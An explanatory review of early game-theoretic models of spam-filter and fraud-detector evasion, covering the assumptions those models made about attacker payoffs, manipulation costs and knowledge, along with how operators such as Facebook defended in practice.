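# Assumptions about attacker payoffs, costs and knowledge in early adversarial learning games

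## What were the early adversarial learning games, and what did they ask the designer to know?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of learning systems whose inputs come partly from people who want the system to make mistakes. The usual early example is the spam filter, which is a classifier, a program that sorts items into classes (here spam and legitimate mail) by patterns found in examples with known classes. Between 2004 and 2013, several groups of researchers modeled the contest between a classifier's designer and an attacker trying to get past it as a mathematical game, with two players, a set of actions for each, and a payoff to each player for every pair of actions. To compute a classifier that would still work after the attacker had reacted to it, they had to specify what the attacker wanted, what a disguise cost him, what he knew, and how well he chose his actions. Some of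 the same questions arise in adversarial training, a later method that trains a model on attacked inputs that an algorithm generates against it as it learns.

### Why a filter changes the mail it receives

Simple statistical filters worked well against spam at first, but spammers learned to add ordinary words to their messages and break up telltale words with stray punctuation. Designers adjusted the filters to catch these tricks, and spammers found new ones, as Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues recounted in *Adversarial Classification* (2004). Each filter therefore partly shaped the mail it later had to sort. By the time of Brückner, Kanzow and Scheffer's *Static Prediction Games for Adversarial Learning Problems* (2012), spammers were writing message templates for whole networks of hijacked computers and designing them to score low on popular filters. Card fraudsters similarly keep their charges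 per transaction and per day below the level that sets off an alarm.

Ordinary training assumes that the training examples and later items are independent draws from one fixed distribution, so a filter that does well on old mail it has not seen should do about as well on new mail. Some learning methods relax this assumption and allow for "concept drift", a distribution that changes over time. Globerson and Roweis (2006), in *Nightmare at Test Time*, give the example of the word "hurricane", which may strongly indicate spam in the training mail but be useless or absent a little later. A learner that tracks drift can cope with this change, which happens whatever the filter does. A spammer, however, drops the word "free" because the filter penalises it, and would drop some other word if the filter penalised that one instead. Dalvi and colleagues pointed out that drift-tracking methods do not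 account for changes that depend on the classifier. Predicting such changes requires a model of the spammer.

The attacks in these games are evasion attacks, in which the attacker alters a malicious item after training so that the classifier labels it innocent. An attacker could also corrupt the training examples, which is called poisoning. Zhou, Kantarcioglu and Xi, in *A survey of game theoretic approach for adversarial machine learning*, consider poisoning harder to carry out because it often requires privileged access to the training data, while anyone who can send a message can disguise one.

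### The game of Dalvi and colleagues

An item in the 2004 game is a list of features, x = (x₁, …, xₙ). For an email, a feature might be whether a particular word appears. Every item is either malicious (+) or innocent (−). The designer chooses a classifier C, a rule that labels each item as malicious or innocent. The attacker chooses a rule A that replaces each malicious item x with an item x′ = A(x), which may be x itself. He cannot change innocent items.

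Two small tables describe what the players want. U_C(c, y) is the designer's utility when the classifier assigns class c to an item whose true class is y. It is typically positive for a correct answer and negative for a mistake. U_A(c, y) is the attacker's utility for the same outcome, before subtracting the cost of any alteration. It is positive when a malicious item passes as innocent and typically negative when the classifier catches it. It is zero for innocent items, however they are classified.

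Against these values stand the costs. The designer may have to pay to measure a feature, which hardly matters for email but matters a good deal in counter-terrorism, where a measurement can take staff and expensive equipment. The attacker pays the manipulation cost W(x, x′), the sum of what he pays for each feature he changes. It covers effort and money and also lost effect, because a spammer gains nothing from a disguise so thorough that the message no longer sells his product. Each player then maximises an average over all items, weighted by their probability P(x, y):

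- Designer: Σ P(x, y) · [U_C(C(A(x)), y) − cost of the features measured]
- Attacker: Σ P(x, y) · [U_A(C(A(x)), y) − W(x, A(x))]

Both lines contain C(A(x)), the class that the designer's rule gives to the item after the attacker alters it. To work out his best action, each player therefore needs some view of what the other will do.

Dalvi and colleagues fixed an order of play that they thought was closer to practice than the textbook solutions. The designer first trains a filter as if nobody were tampering with the mail. The attacker then plays his best response, the action that gives him the highest payoff against that filter. Finally, the designer plays a best response to the attacker's disguises. They mainly worked out this single round, though in principle the two players can keep responding to each other indefinitely.

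The first filter is a naive Bayes classifier, which treats features as independent. For each feature of an item, it takes the logarithm of the ratio between the feature's frequency in malicious training examples and its frequency in innocent ones. The item's score is the sum of these logarithms plus a term for how common malicious items are overall. The filter blocks items that score above a threshold, which is determined by the designer's utilities. The worse it is to block an innocent item, the higher the threshold.

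Each possible change to an item has a cost to the attacker and lowers the item's score by a certain amount. The attacker looks for the lowest-cost set of changes that brings the score down to the threshold. Dalvi and colleagues call the altered item the original's "minimum cost camouflage". Finding it is a version of the knapsack problem, in which one picks objects with different weights and values under a weight limit. The attacker sends the disguised item only if the changes cost less than he gains by passing, U_A(−, +) − U_A(+, +).

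Suppose the filter gives a spam message a score 2.5 above the threshold. The spammer can add innocent words, each of which lowers the score by 1 and costs him 1. Passing the filter is worth 20 to him, and a blocked message is worth nothing. Two added words leave the score 0.5 above the threshold, and a third brings it to 0.5 below, so the message passes. Those three words cost him 3, so he nets 17. A fourth would cut that to 16. If the message started 20.5 above the threshold, he would need 21 words, which would cost more than delivery is worth, so he would send it unchanged and the filter would block it.

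The designer's reply reasons backwards from this. For each arriving message x′, the revised filter adds up the probabilities of all the spam messages for which x′ would have been the cheapest disguise:

P_A(x′ | +) = Σ P(x | +), summed over every x for which A(x) = x′

A message that scores 0.5 below the threshold and contains three of the innocent words becomes more suspect, because removing any one of them would put it back above the threshold. That fits a spammer who incurs a cost for each added word and adds no more than he needs. A message 3 below the threshold does not become more suspect, because such a spammer would have stopped adding words sooner. Oddly, the revised filter lets through undisguised spam that scores 2.5 above the threshold, on the reasoning that the attacker would have added three words and so cannot have sent it. Dalvi and colleagues noted that legitimate mail benefits,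 since some innocent messages that the first filter blocked now pass.

The calculation depends on five assumptions, which the paper states openly. In plain words they are:

1. Both players know everything relevant about the game: the designer's utilities and measuring costs, the attacker's utilities and manipulation costs, and the trained naive Bayes model down to its word probabilities.
2. The attacker believes that the designer does not know he exists, and so plans against the plain naive Bayes filter.
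3. The designer believes that the attacker always carries out the best plan against that filter.
4. The attacker has not tampered with the training examples.
5. Manipulation costs behave like distances. A change always costs something, leaving a feature alone costs nothing, and going straight from one value to another never costs more than going by way of a third.

Under the first assumption, both players know each other's payoffs and available actions, which game theorists call complete information. Common knowledge is a stronger condition, under which both players also know that the other knows, know that this is known, and so on indefinitely. The 2004 game has complete information but not common knowledge, because the attacker is wrong about what the designer knows. Researchers now call an attack adaptive if it is designed with knowledge of the particular defence it is tested on. His attack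 is adaptive against the first filter but not against the revised one, because he is still using the plan he made for the first.

Dalvi and colleagues thought it unlikely that real players would know all this, but plausible that each side could roughly guess the other's parameters. They left the case of imprecise knowledge for future work.

### Zero-sum, Nash, Stackelberg and Bayesian versions

In a zero-sum game, one player's gain is the other's loss. The designer's cautious solution, called minimax, is to choose the classifier whose worst possible result is least bad. Globerson and Roweis built such a game, in which the attacker may delete up to K features from each item and deletes those that contribute most to correct classification. K is a perturbation budget, a fixed limit on how far the attacker may change an input, and it replaces an explicit cost. The designer does not need to know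 what the attacker wants, because the model assumes that he aims to do as much harm as possible.

A Nash equilibrium is a pair of actions from which neither player gains by changing his own action alone. It suits games in which the players move at the same time and their interests conflict but are not exact opposites. A spammer, for example, wants revenue, which is not the same as a high error rate for the filter. In *Nash Equilibria of Static Prediction Games* (2009), Brückner and Scheffer looked for conditions under which a game between filter and spammer has exactly one such equilibrium. Kanzow later found a flaw in their proof, and the three gave new conditions in a joint paper in 2012. In that paper they also state when it is rational to play the equilibrium: the players must move simultaneously, each must know both cost functions and both sets of possible actions, each must try to minimize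 his own cost, and there must be only one equilibrium. If there were two, each player might pick a different one and both could do very badly. Complete information here means that each player knows the other's payoffs, but he still does not see the other's move.

A Stackelberg game has a leader, who commits first, and a follower, who observes the commitment and responds. Brückner and Scheffer (2011), in *Stackelberg Games for Adversarial Prediction Problems*, make the designer the leader, reasoning that a spammer can probe a finished filter before writing messages. The designer works out how the attacker would respond to each possible filter and picks the one that performs best after that response. Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton (2010), in *Classifier evaluation and attribute selection against active adversaries*, and Liu and Chawla (2010), in *Mining Adversarial Patterns via Regularized Loss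 Minimization*, make the attacker the leader. The attacker changes the data first, and the designer readjusts the classifier after seeing the change.

In a Bayesian game, a player does not know the other's payoffs exactly and assigns probabilities to the possibilities. Dasgupta and Collins (2019), in *A Survey of Game Theoretic Approaches for Adversarial Machine Learning*, explain this using "types". In the three-word example, one type of spammer might value delivery at 20 and another at only 2. The first adds three words, but the second leaves the message alone because adding them would cost more than delivery is worth. A designer who thinks the types have probabilities of 70 and 30 per cent can weight the two responses by those figures. Großhans and colleagues built a game on this principle in 2013. The name does not refer to the naive Bayes classifier, which uses probabilities about messages,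 not about the attacker's payoffs.

The 2004 paper describes a game in which the players move in turn, but surveys do not always classify it that way. Zhou and colleagues place it among the simultaneous games, and Dasgupta and Collins write that both players use Nash equilibrium strategies. The paper states, omitting the proof for lack of space, that an equilibrium always exists in the special case where each change either costs one unit or is impossible. It leaves open whether one always exists in other cases.

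### What the designer had to write down

The designer had to supply different quantities in each model. The 2004 game required the attacker's gain from passing the filter and the cost of every change he might make to every feature. Globerson and Roweis's model required a single number, K. In Brückner and Scheffer's 2011 game, the attacker has a loss that rises with the filter's score for his message, and a cost proportional to the squared distance between the original message and the altered one. The designer chooses the form of the loss and the weight on the distance. If the loss is linear, the simplest form, the attacker's best response is to shift every message in the same direction, the one that lowers the filter's score fastest, by an amount that grows as the weight on distance shrinks. The designer allows for this by requiring a wider safety margin for spam than for legitimate mail.

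Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues require the designer to know more. Their attacker earns a profit on each malicious item that gets through, and the profit falls the further he has moved the item from its original form. In their example, malicious software sends spam from other people's computers, and a detector raises an alarm when a machine sends more than a certain number of emails. The attacker could avoid the alarm by sending almost no emails, but he would earn almost nothing. If the designer lowered the limit, the detector would flag too many innocent machines. Between these extremes is an equilibrium, where neither player gains by changing strategy. To find it, the designer needs to know the attacker's profit function, the set of changes open to him, and the distribution of malicious items before anyone disguised them. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues suggest estimating that distribution from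 the earliest examples available, such as spam from the mid-1990s. Each player also has to know the other's utility function. According to Zhou and colleagues, Liu and Chawla relaxed that requirement so that only the attacker's payoff function is necessary.

The same survey describes a 2012 model by Zhou, Kantarcioglu and two co-authors with two kinds of attacker. A "free-range" attacker can move an item anywhere within the valid range of each feature. A "restrained" attacker is penalized for moving an item so far that it loses its malicious use, and the designer sets how severe this attacker's attacks may be.

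| Model | Attacker's goal | Cost or budget | Who knows what | Classifier | Test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dalvi and colleagues, 2004 | Pass malicious items as innocent, net of cost | A price for each changed feature, added up | Both know all parameters; the attacker thinks the designer unaware of him | Naive Bayes | Two email collections, Ling-Spam and Email-Data |
| Globerson and Roweis, 2006 | Greatest loss to the designer | Up to K deleted features per item | The attacker deletes with the classifier in view; the designer sets K | Linear support vector machine | Synthetic data, handwritten digits, the SpamBase collection, one author's mailbox |
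| Brückner and Scheffer, 2009 | Lowest cost to himself | Penalty on the size of the change; limits on each feature; spam only | Payoffs known; neither sees the other's move | Linear | 65,000 public and 40,000 private emails |
| Liu and Chawla, 2010 | Highest payoff to himself, moving first | Convex loss over changes to the data | Only the attacker's payoff has to be known; the designer sees his move | Classifier defined by a set of weights | Synthetic and real data |
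| Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, 2010 | Profit from items that pass | Profit falls as the change grows | Each knows the other's utility; the designer sees the attacker's move | Any type in principle; mostly Bayesian classifiers | Simulated data and online loan data |
| Brückner and Scheffer, 2011 | Low filter scores at low cost | Squared distance from the original | The attacker sees the finished filter; the designer knows his costs | Linear, with a kernel version | Four email collections of about 75,000 to 170,000 messages |
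| Zhou and colleagues, 2012 | Greatest loss to the designer | Valid feature ranges, or a penalty on distance | The designer assumes the kind and severity of attack | Support vector machine | Test items altered by mild and severe attacks |
| Brückner and colleagues, 2012 | Lowest cost to himself | Penalty on distance between original and altered data | Both know both cost functions; neither sees the other's move | Logistic regression and support vector machine, linear and kernel versions | Several email collections, one from a mail provider |
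| Großhans and colleagues, 2013 | Lowest cost to himself | Cost of changes, not exactly known to the designer | The designer holds probabilities over the attacker's costs | Linear regression model | Email |

A support vector machine, which appears in several rows, is a classifier that places the boundary between two classes with the widest possible margin on either side. A kernel version uses a measure of similarity between items to draw a curved boundary instead of a straight one.

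The word "attacker" also covers different people in different rows. In Dalvi and colleagues' game, the attacker controls only the malicious items. In their 2011 and 2012 games, Brückner and colleagues combine all email senders, honest and dishonest, into a single player. They weight messages individually because the sender's loss from a wrongly blocked newsletter differs from the loss from a blocked spam message.

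## Were these classifiers used in practice, and what did operators do instead?

Companies that run spam filters, fraud detectors and malware scanners have published almost nothing about using game-theoretic classifiers in production. The view that these classifiers were rarely used outside research rests mainly on this lack of reports. The lack of reports is some evidence, since researchers usually mention a deployment when they have one. But some use may have gone unreported, because companies keep their detection systems private and a spammer who learned that a filter was designed to anticipate his next move could plan around it.

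In 2004, Dalvi and colleagues described existing practice as "repeated, manual, ad hoc reconstruction of the classifier". They meant their paper as a first step towards automating that work. They also wrote that game theory in general had found limited practical use because it assumes that the opponent plays optimally and because its equilibria are often too hard to compute.

The closest thing to a report of production use is in the acknowledgements of Brückner's doctoral thesis, *Prediction Games* (2012). He thanks the hosting company STRATO for financing his studies through a joint project on spam filtering, and for the chance to "translate my findings into practice". He also thanks STRATO's developers for their patience while he implemented his algorithms, but doesn't say which algorithms these were. They may have included the Nash or Stackelberg filters, but he had also co-written a paper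 on large-scale spam filtering in 2006, before his first paper on the games. In his conclusion, he writes that most of the thesis's methods still required a lot of computation and that some were not directly applicable to filters trained on millions of emails, which gives some reason to doubt that STRATO used the game-based filters.

### What operators did

*Facebook Immune System*, by Stein, Chen and Mangla, is the most detailed account by an operator. It describes Facebook's defences against spam, fake accounts and phishing (tricking people into giving away their passwords). By March 2011 the system was checking 25 billion user actions a day. Its classifiers were standard methods, including random forests, support vector machines, logistic regression and a form of boosting. The engineers knew they faced an adaptive opponent, and they put most of their effort into reacting quickly.

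Facebook divided each attack into four phases. In the first, the attacker spreads his messages undetected. In the second, Facebook notices the attack and prepares a response. In the third, the response works for a time, and in the fourth, the attacker notices it and changes his method. Facebook tried to shorten the first two phases and lengthen the last two until the attack was no longer profitable.

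User feedback helped with the first two. People marked messages as spam, deleted posts and rejected friend requests, and the classifiers learned from these actions. Engineers could load new models and features without restarting anything, and some models received new training data every second or more often. Attackers also tried to manipulate the reports, so Facebook tracked how reliable each reporter was and limited how often anyone could report.

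To lengthen the last two phases, the engineers favoured features that were expensive for the attacker to change. When phishers inserted punctuation and images to get past text filters, Facebook turned to features of the sender's network address, which forced them to send through hijacked computers and proxy networks. This is a much weaker form of the manipulation cost in the 2004 game, because the engineers only had to know that a new address costs more than new wording, not the price of either or the value of a delivered message. They also concealed some of their responses by letting a suspected phisher still see his own messages after Facebook had hidden them from everyone else.

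Analysts at Facebook wrote rules that used the classifiers' scores. One rule, for example, sent a private message to the spam folder if it contained a link, scored above 0.41 on a classifier for fake accounts and scored above 0.74 on a classifier for bad links. To test a rule, Facebook could exempt a small group of users from it and compare them with everyone else.

Eleven years later, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, described Facebook's spam defences as four layers. An attacker has to get past all of them:

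1. The first layer looks for automation, such as scripts and bots, and so blocks anyone who tries to learn about the system by sending it many requests in a short time.
2. The second checks whether the account or access token is legitimate.
3. The third looks for abnormal activity, such as acting too fast or contacting people in unusual patterns.
4. The fourth examines the content itself, for example for nudity or hate speech.

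The classifier in the early games corresponds roughly to the fourth layer. A blocked attacker usually cannot tell which layer caught them, and the same post may lead to a ban, a removal, a CAPTCHA (a puzzle meant to stop bots) or no immediate action. Mail providers use a similar mixture, scoring senders by their past record and refusing connections from addresses on shared blocklists, so a carefully worded message may still be blocked if it comes from a machine with a bad history.

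### Fresh labels and false alarms

Correctly predicting an attacker's next disguise helps only from when the attacker adopts it until the ordinary filter learns to recognise it. That could take a long time when staff rebuilt filters by hand. If users report the new messages within minutes and the filter retrains on those reports, predicting the disguise helps much less. A designer who waits for the reports also avoids the risk of predicting the wrong disguise.

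Some of Brückner's own results support this. He gave more weight to the old emails that most resembled the new, unlabelled mail, but this did not help on most of his collections. One possible reason, he suggested, was that the old spam might advertise watches and the new spam drugs. A model in which the attacker makes small changes to the old watch advertisements would not predict the drug advertisements either, but user reports of the first few would reveal them.

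Retraining also has weaknesses. David Freeman, a research scientist at Facebook, listed getting good labels and keeping models from "forgetting the past" among the practical problems. Reports come only after somebody has received the message. Stein and colleagues graphed one phishing attack hour by hour. The system detected it in the eighth hour, after the attacker had been taking over accounts and using them to reach more people. A filter designed in advance to catch the attack might have protected some of those users.

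False alarms are the other reason for caution. Brückner describes a mail provider's goal as catching most spam while blocking almost no legitimate mail. A filter built to catch disguised spam may have to treat more kinds of message as suspicious, and if spammers never use those disguises, the provider blocks legitimate mail without catching more spam.

Samsinger, Merkle and colleagues (2021), in *When Should You Defend Your Classifier?*, worked out when a defence of this kind pays. Let ρ be the share of inputs that an attacker has altered. A classifier's overall rate of correct answers is then

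(1 − ρ) × accuracy on untouched inputs + ρ × accuracy on attacked inputs.

They applied this to published results for an image classifier, where a defence had lowered accuracy on untouched images from 95.2 to 87.3 per cent and raised it on attacked ones. The undefended classifier did better overall as long as attackers had altered less than about 17 per cent of the images. This calculation treats all mistakes as equally bad. If a mistake on an untouched image were five times as bad as one on an attacked image, the break-even point would rise to about half of all images.

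These numbers come from pictures and do not apply directly to email, where the share of malicious items can be high. Not every game-theoretic filter causes more false alarms. For example, the revised filter of 2004 let through some legitimate messages that the original had blocked.

Facebook's account also complicates the argument. Stein and colleagues were willing to accept more false alarms in return for speed, preferring a 2 per cent false-alarm rate today, on an attack affecting 1,000 users, to a 1 per cent rate tomorrow, on the same attack affecting 100,000. It probably helped that a false alarm at Facebook need not mean a lost message, since the system could ask a doubtful user to prove their identity instead of blocking them. A mail filter that silently discards messages doesn't have that option. The harm from false alarms therefore depends on what the operator does with a suspicious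 item, and it weighs most heavily against prediction where the operator can only deliver or discard the item.

### What practitioners reported

Later surveys of practitioners covered attacks on machine learning in general. They were not designed to count game-theoretic classifiers, and most respondents did not run spam filters, so the surveys are better evidence of practitioners' priorities than of what they deployed.

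For *Adversarial Machine Learning* (2020), Siva Kumar, Nyström and colleagues interviewed people at 28 organisations, ten of them in cybersecurity. Of the 25 that gave a usable answer, 22 said they lacked the right tools to secure their machine learning systems. (The paper's introduction gives the figure as 25 out of 28.) Only five had a working knowledge of adversarial machine learning. Asked which attack would hurt them most, ten chose poisoning and two chose adversarial examples, which are inputs altered, often very slightly, to make a model misclassify them. One security analyst said that the main threats were targeted phishing emails and malware, and that adversarial machine learning "looks futuristic".

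Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues surveyed 139 practitioners for *Machine Learning Security in Industry* (2022). About 17 per cent had seen someone circumvent an AI system, but only five of their descriptions concerned attacks on the learning system itself. Three of the five were evasion, and respondents doubted that two of these, both recognition errors in autonomous vehicles, were intentional. Respondents who considered evasion irrelevant to their work mostly said that an attacker could not reach the data (11 replies), that the attack did not fit their use of the model (10) or that nobody would have a motive (7).

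None of those reasons would apply to a spam filter, which takes its input from strangers with an obvious motive to evade it. Only 15 of the respondents worked in IT security, and Grosse and colleagues found that they rated evasion as significantly more relevant than the rest did. The low overall concern is therefore poor evidence about the people the early games were meant for.

A more recent survey, *Comparative Insights on Adversarial Machine Learning from Industry and Academia* (Kakkad, Chung and colleagues, 2026), adds little. Its respondents were 12 professionals, some recruited at a conference in 2023. Those with a security education were more concerned about attacks on machine learning, while a background in machine learning alone made no significant difference. Even the finding about security education is weak evidence, given 12 respondents and several statistical tests.

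The case studies in Apruzzese and colleagues are more relevant because they examine attackers' behaviour. One concerns a security company's commercial phishing detector, which compares images of web pages with the brands they imitate. In July 2022 it analysed hundreds of thousands of pages, and for the 40 most targeted domains it marked 9,174 as uncertain and passed them to human analysts. Two of the researchers had to review 4,600 of these to find 100 that looked like deliberate evasion. The attackers had blurred, cropped or stretched logos, changed the style of the brand's name or left it out. Nothing suggested that anyone had used gradients, which show how each small change to an input would affect a model's score.

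However, the sample contains only pages the detector was uncertain about, so the analysts would never have seen a page disguised well enough to make the detector confident that it was innocent. The study also concedes that it cannot prove how an attacker arrived at a particular page. It does establish that low-effort tricks were common and that some of them worked.

In a 2022 exchange that Apruzzese and colleagues quote, Konstantin Berlin, head of AI at the security firm Sophos, explained why adversarial examples were not his company's main concern. He argued that a criminal's main expense is engineering a tool that produces many different attacks without leaving a recognisable mark on them, rather than computing an adversarial example. Plenty of simpler attacks already got past detection, so he saw no reason to put this one first, and a company that reasons this way will work first on attacks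 it has already seen.

### The security games at Los Angeles airport

Some Stackelberg games with guessed payoffs did go into daily use, in physical security. In 2007 the police at Los Angeles International Airport began using ARMOR, a program built by James Pita, Milind Tambe and colleagues at the University of Southern California. It scheduled checkpoints on the roads into the airport and dog patrols in the terminals. The police were the leader in the game, because an attacker could watch their patrols for weeks before choosing a target. ARMOR computed how often to cover each place and then drew the schedule at random, so that an attacker who had watched the patrols still could not tell where the police would be on a given day. It used a Bayesian game, with probabilities over several types of attacker.

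The airport's security officials estimated the payoffs. For each target and each type of attacker, they gave four numbers, which rated how good or bad an attack would be for each side with and without police covering the target. Nobody could check these estimates against a real terrorist's preferences, but the airport used the program anyway. Having to assume the attacker's payoffs therefore doesn't by itself keep a game from being used.

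Assumed payoffs were easier to accept at the airport than in a spam filter, partly because the airport had few possible actions. Three dog teams, for instance, can cover three of eight terminals in only 56 ways. A spam filter with ten yes-or-no features has 1,024 possible messages, and the number of ways to sort them into spam and legitimate mail has 309 digits. Having few actions let officials go through the targets one by one and put a value on each, though it was not strictly necessary, since a later program for the US Federal Air Marshals Service handled far more possible schedules.

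Attacks on airports were also too rare for the police to wait for examples and retrain, as spam filter operators could when users marked messages as spam. Their alternative to the game was a schedule made up by people, who tend to fall into patterns. A wrong payoff did limited damage, because it moved some patrols from one terminal to another and left the schedule unpredictable. The rarity of attacks also makes it difficult to say how well the games worked, because without attacks there is no test of whether the officials' numbers were right.

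## How could a designer know what the attacker wants and what evasion costs him?

Security officials at Los Angeles airport knew its terminals, so they could put a value on an attack on each one. The researchers who built the early classifier games had nobody to ask about spammers. They mostly chose the attacker's payoffs themselves so that they could run an experiment, and only occasionally tried to estimate them from data.

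### Units, words and characters

In their experiments, Dalvi and colleagues gave the spammer 20 units for each spam message that passed the filter and nothing for any other outcome. They tried three rules for what a disguise costs him:

- He can only add words, at 1 unit per word.
- He can only add words, at 0.1 units per character.
- He can only replace words with synonyms from WordNet, a database of English words, at 1 unit per replacement.

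He can therefore add up to 20 words, add up to 200 characters, or substitute up to 20 synonyms. Each rule describes a different spammer. The first leaves his sales text unchanged and adds whichever words lower the filter's score most, regardless of length. The second prefers short words, since a four-letter word costs him 0.4 and a ten-letter word costs 1. Dalvi and colleagues called this case hypothetical because it fits someone who pays for each bit he transmits, and a spammer who sends through other people's computers doesn't. The third wants to keep his meaning, so he can't replace a telltale word that has no synonym.

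Only the ratio between the 20 and the 1 affects what the spammer does, so doubling both numbers would not change the messages he sends. Dalvi and colleagues therefore assume that one delivered message is worth twenty words of padding, and they give no source for this. They varied the designer's penalty for blocking a legitimate message, trying 10, 100 and 1,000, but kept the spammer's gain at 20 throughout.

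The revised filter's results depended on the cost rule. With the lowest penalty for blocking legitimate mail, it missed 93 of the 481 spam messages in one collection when the spammer added words and 164 when he swapped synonyms. It was given the correct rule in both cases. With the wrong numbers, it can do worse than a plain filter that takes no account of the attacker. In the three-word example, the revised filter delivers the undisguised message because it is built on the assumption that a spammer gains 20 from delivery and so would have disguised it. If delivery is worth only 2 to him, he sends the message as it is, and the revised filter lets in spam that the plain one would have blocked.

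### Profit and penalty in the game of Kantarcıoğlu, Xi and Clifton

Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues put the attacker's gain and his cost into one formula. If he changes an item from x₀ to x and it gets past the classifier, he earns

k − a · |x − x₀|, or zero if this is negative.

Here k is the profit from an untouched item and a is the penalty for each unit of change. In the simplest simulations by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues, k is 1, innocent items cluster around the value 5 and malicious ones around 1. With a penalty of 0.2, a typical malicious item moved to 5 would keep only a fifth of its profit. At about this penalty, the attacker's profit at equilibrium drops close to zero and the classifier's error starts to fall steeply. Much smaller penalties do not stop him, and raising the penalty beyond a certain point has little further effect. A designer could therefore use a rough estimate of the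 penalty, provided he knew whether the true penalty was above or below the critical value. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues wrote that finding such values for a given feature "remains a challenge".

They also tried the game on real data from the online lender Lending Club. The attacker is an applicant who will not repay and improves his application to get the loan. They set his profit at $8,978.80, the average amount applicants asked for. They assumed that improving any of five features, including the credit score and the balance on revolving credit, by one level would cost him $500. The other features, such as home ownership, which the lender never verified, cost nothing to change.

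A naive Bayes classifier classified 89.95 per cent of the original applications correctly. Accuracy fell to between 61 and 62 per cent when the simulated applicants could change everything without penalty, and was 72.28 per cent with the $500 penalty. Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues repeated the $500 run with penalties of $300, $400 and $600, got similar accuracy each time, and concluded that mild variations in the penalty hardly matter.

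This test is weaker than it looks. They divided each continuous feature into ten levels, so an applicant could climb at most nine, and their method worked out his best changes for one feature at a time. Nine levels at $600 each cost $5,400, still well below his assumed profit, so he could afford any change to any single feature at every penalty they tried. Either a penalty of $2,000 a level or an assumed profit of $2,000 would have made some of those changes unprofitable. The starting data were partly invented too. To get enough bad loans, they took applications that the lender had removed from its site, lowered the credit score by three bands, tripled the debt-to-income ratio and cut the income to a third.

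A simulation by Kantarcıoğlu and colleagues gives some reason to worry less about the penalty. It compared five features, numbered from the smallest penalty to the largest. With the fifth feature alone, the error rose from 4.8 to 30 per cent after the attacker reacted, while with the first alone it rose only from 15.0 to 15.2 per cent. The malicious items already varied widely on the first feature, so moving them gained the attacker little. They concluded that, for features of this kind, the spread of the malicious items seemed to matter more than the penalty. A designer can measure that spread if he has malicious items that nobody has yet disguised.

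They also pointed out that a designer can sometimes set the cost himself. A lender can make lying about home ownership expensive by checking it, and can rerun the model with a higher penalty to see whether the checks would be worthwhile. A mail provider has less control over the cost of adding a word to an email.

### An attempt to learn the cost from old mail

Brückner and colleagues tried to estimate the manipulation cost instead of assuming it. As in the 2011 game, that cost is a weight times the squared distance between the original and altered messages. A second number, for the designer, controls how closely the filter fits its training examples.

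They sorted each of four email collections by date. The oldest 2,000 messages were for training, the next 2,000 were the hold-out mail, and the rest were the test mail. To tune the two numbers, they drew 400 messages from each of the first two portions, trained filters on the older sample with many combinations of the numbers, and compared the filters on the newer sample. They repeated this ten times. They reasoned that spammers must already have changed their mail somewhat between the first portion and the second, so the weight that best predicted this change should also suit later changes.

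Tuning on the hold-out mail worked for the designer's weight but not for the attacker's, because changing the attacker's weight made almost no difference to how well the filter did on that mail. The two weights together had a much stronger effect on the test mail, but Brückner and colleagues do not say whether this was true of the attacker's weight alone. They concluded that the attacker's weight is difficult to estimate without labelled mail from the period in which the filter will run, or some other knowledge of the senders. For the rest of the paper they fixed it at 8 for one of their two filters and 2 for the other, since these values had generally done best on the hold-out mail.

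The same weight can produce different behaviour in different collections of mail. With the weight at 8, the model's spammer added an average of 22.5 words per message and deleted 31.2 in the mail provider's collection, but added 8.6 and deleted 10.9 in the collection from public mailing lists. A designer could roughly check such figures against real spam, but he would need to know what the messages looked like before the spammer changed them.

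More old mail would not necessarily have helped. The spammer in the three-word example adds three words whether delivery is worth 20 or 200 to him, so his messages show only that it is worth more than 3. His behavior in the two cases would differ only against a filter that takes, say, thirty words to get past, and if no such filter has been running, no existing mail can distinguish them. Past data can put an upper limit on the value of delivery only if some spammers gave up because a disguise cost too much. Even then, the designer has to distinguish those spammers from ones who never tried.

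The test mail had a similar limitation. Its senders were responding to whatever filters were running at the time, and none of them had faced the filters in the paper. A weight tuned on that mail would have reflected all the changes in spam over the following months or years, whatever their cause, including changes in what the spammers were selling. Such a weight may be useful in a filter, but it doesn't measure the cost of evading that filter.

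### When the cost has the wrong form

So far the question has been how large the cost is. A designer can also be wrong about which changes are expensive. Most games that use an explicit cost treat it as some kind of distance, often a weighted sum over features:

c(x′, x) = Σ aᵢ · |x′ᵢ − xᵢ|

Here x is the message the spammer would like to send, x′ is the one he does send, and aᵢ is how much feature i matters to him. If every aᵢ is 1 and each feature records whether a word is present, replacing "money" with "cash" has a cost of 2, because one word is removed and another is added. Replacing "money" with "giraffe" has the same cost, but the two changes are very different to the spammer because only the first leaves his offer intact.

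Li and Vorobeychik studied the consequences of this in *Feature Cross-Substitution in Adversarial Classification* (2014). They grouped interchangeable features into classes, such as synonyms or a word and its misspellings, and wrote a cost function in which a swap within a class costs 0. Replacing "money" with "cash" therefore costs 0, while deleting "money" without a replacement still costs 1. Under the synonym rule of 2004, the same swap costs 1. The three models thus assign this swap costs of 0, 1 and 2.

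Li and Vorobeychik ran experiments on two email collections and a set of internet advertisements, using naive Bayes, two support vector machines and a neural network. They trained each classifier on different numbers of features, from 5 up to 1,000 in the largest collection. They simulated an attacker who starts from each malicious item in the test data and searches for the lowest-cost version that gets past the classifier. He can query the classifier only a limited number of times, and he sends the original if the lowest-cost version he finds exceeds his cost budget. To form the classes for the email experiments, they grouped words that differ by at most two letters.

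Free swaps lowered the cost of evasion far below what the distance formula predicts, and the gap was wider for larger classes. The attacker therefore stayed within his budget far more often, and the classifiers' error on attacked data rose. Li and Vorobeychik (2018), in *Evasion-Robust Classification on Binary Domains*, also allowed differences of three and four letters, and the error grew with the size of the classes.

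Feature selection made the problem worse. Designers commonly drop features that contribute little to accuracy, so a spam filter might keep "money" and drop "cash" because "money" is more frequent in the training spam. The spammer can then replace "money" with "cash", which the filter ignores. In the experiments, reaching the lowest error usually took more features with an attacker than without one.

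Letter-by-letter similarity is a crude guide to what spammers can swap. "Cash" and "cast" differ by one letter, but a spammer can't use one for the other, so the real cost probably lies between the two formulas. Li and Vorobeychik also had to choose the attacker's budgets, as everyone before them had. They compared filters against attackers with cost budgets of 5 and 20.

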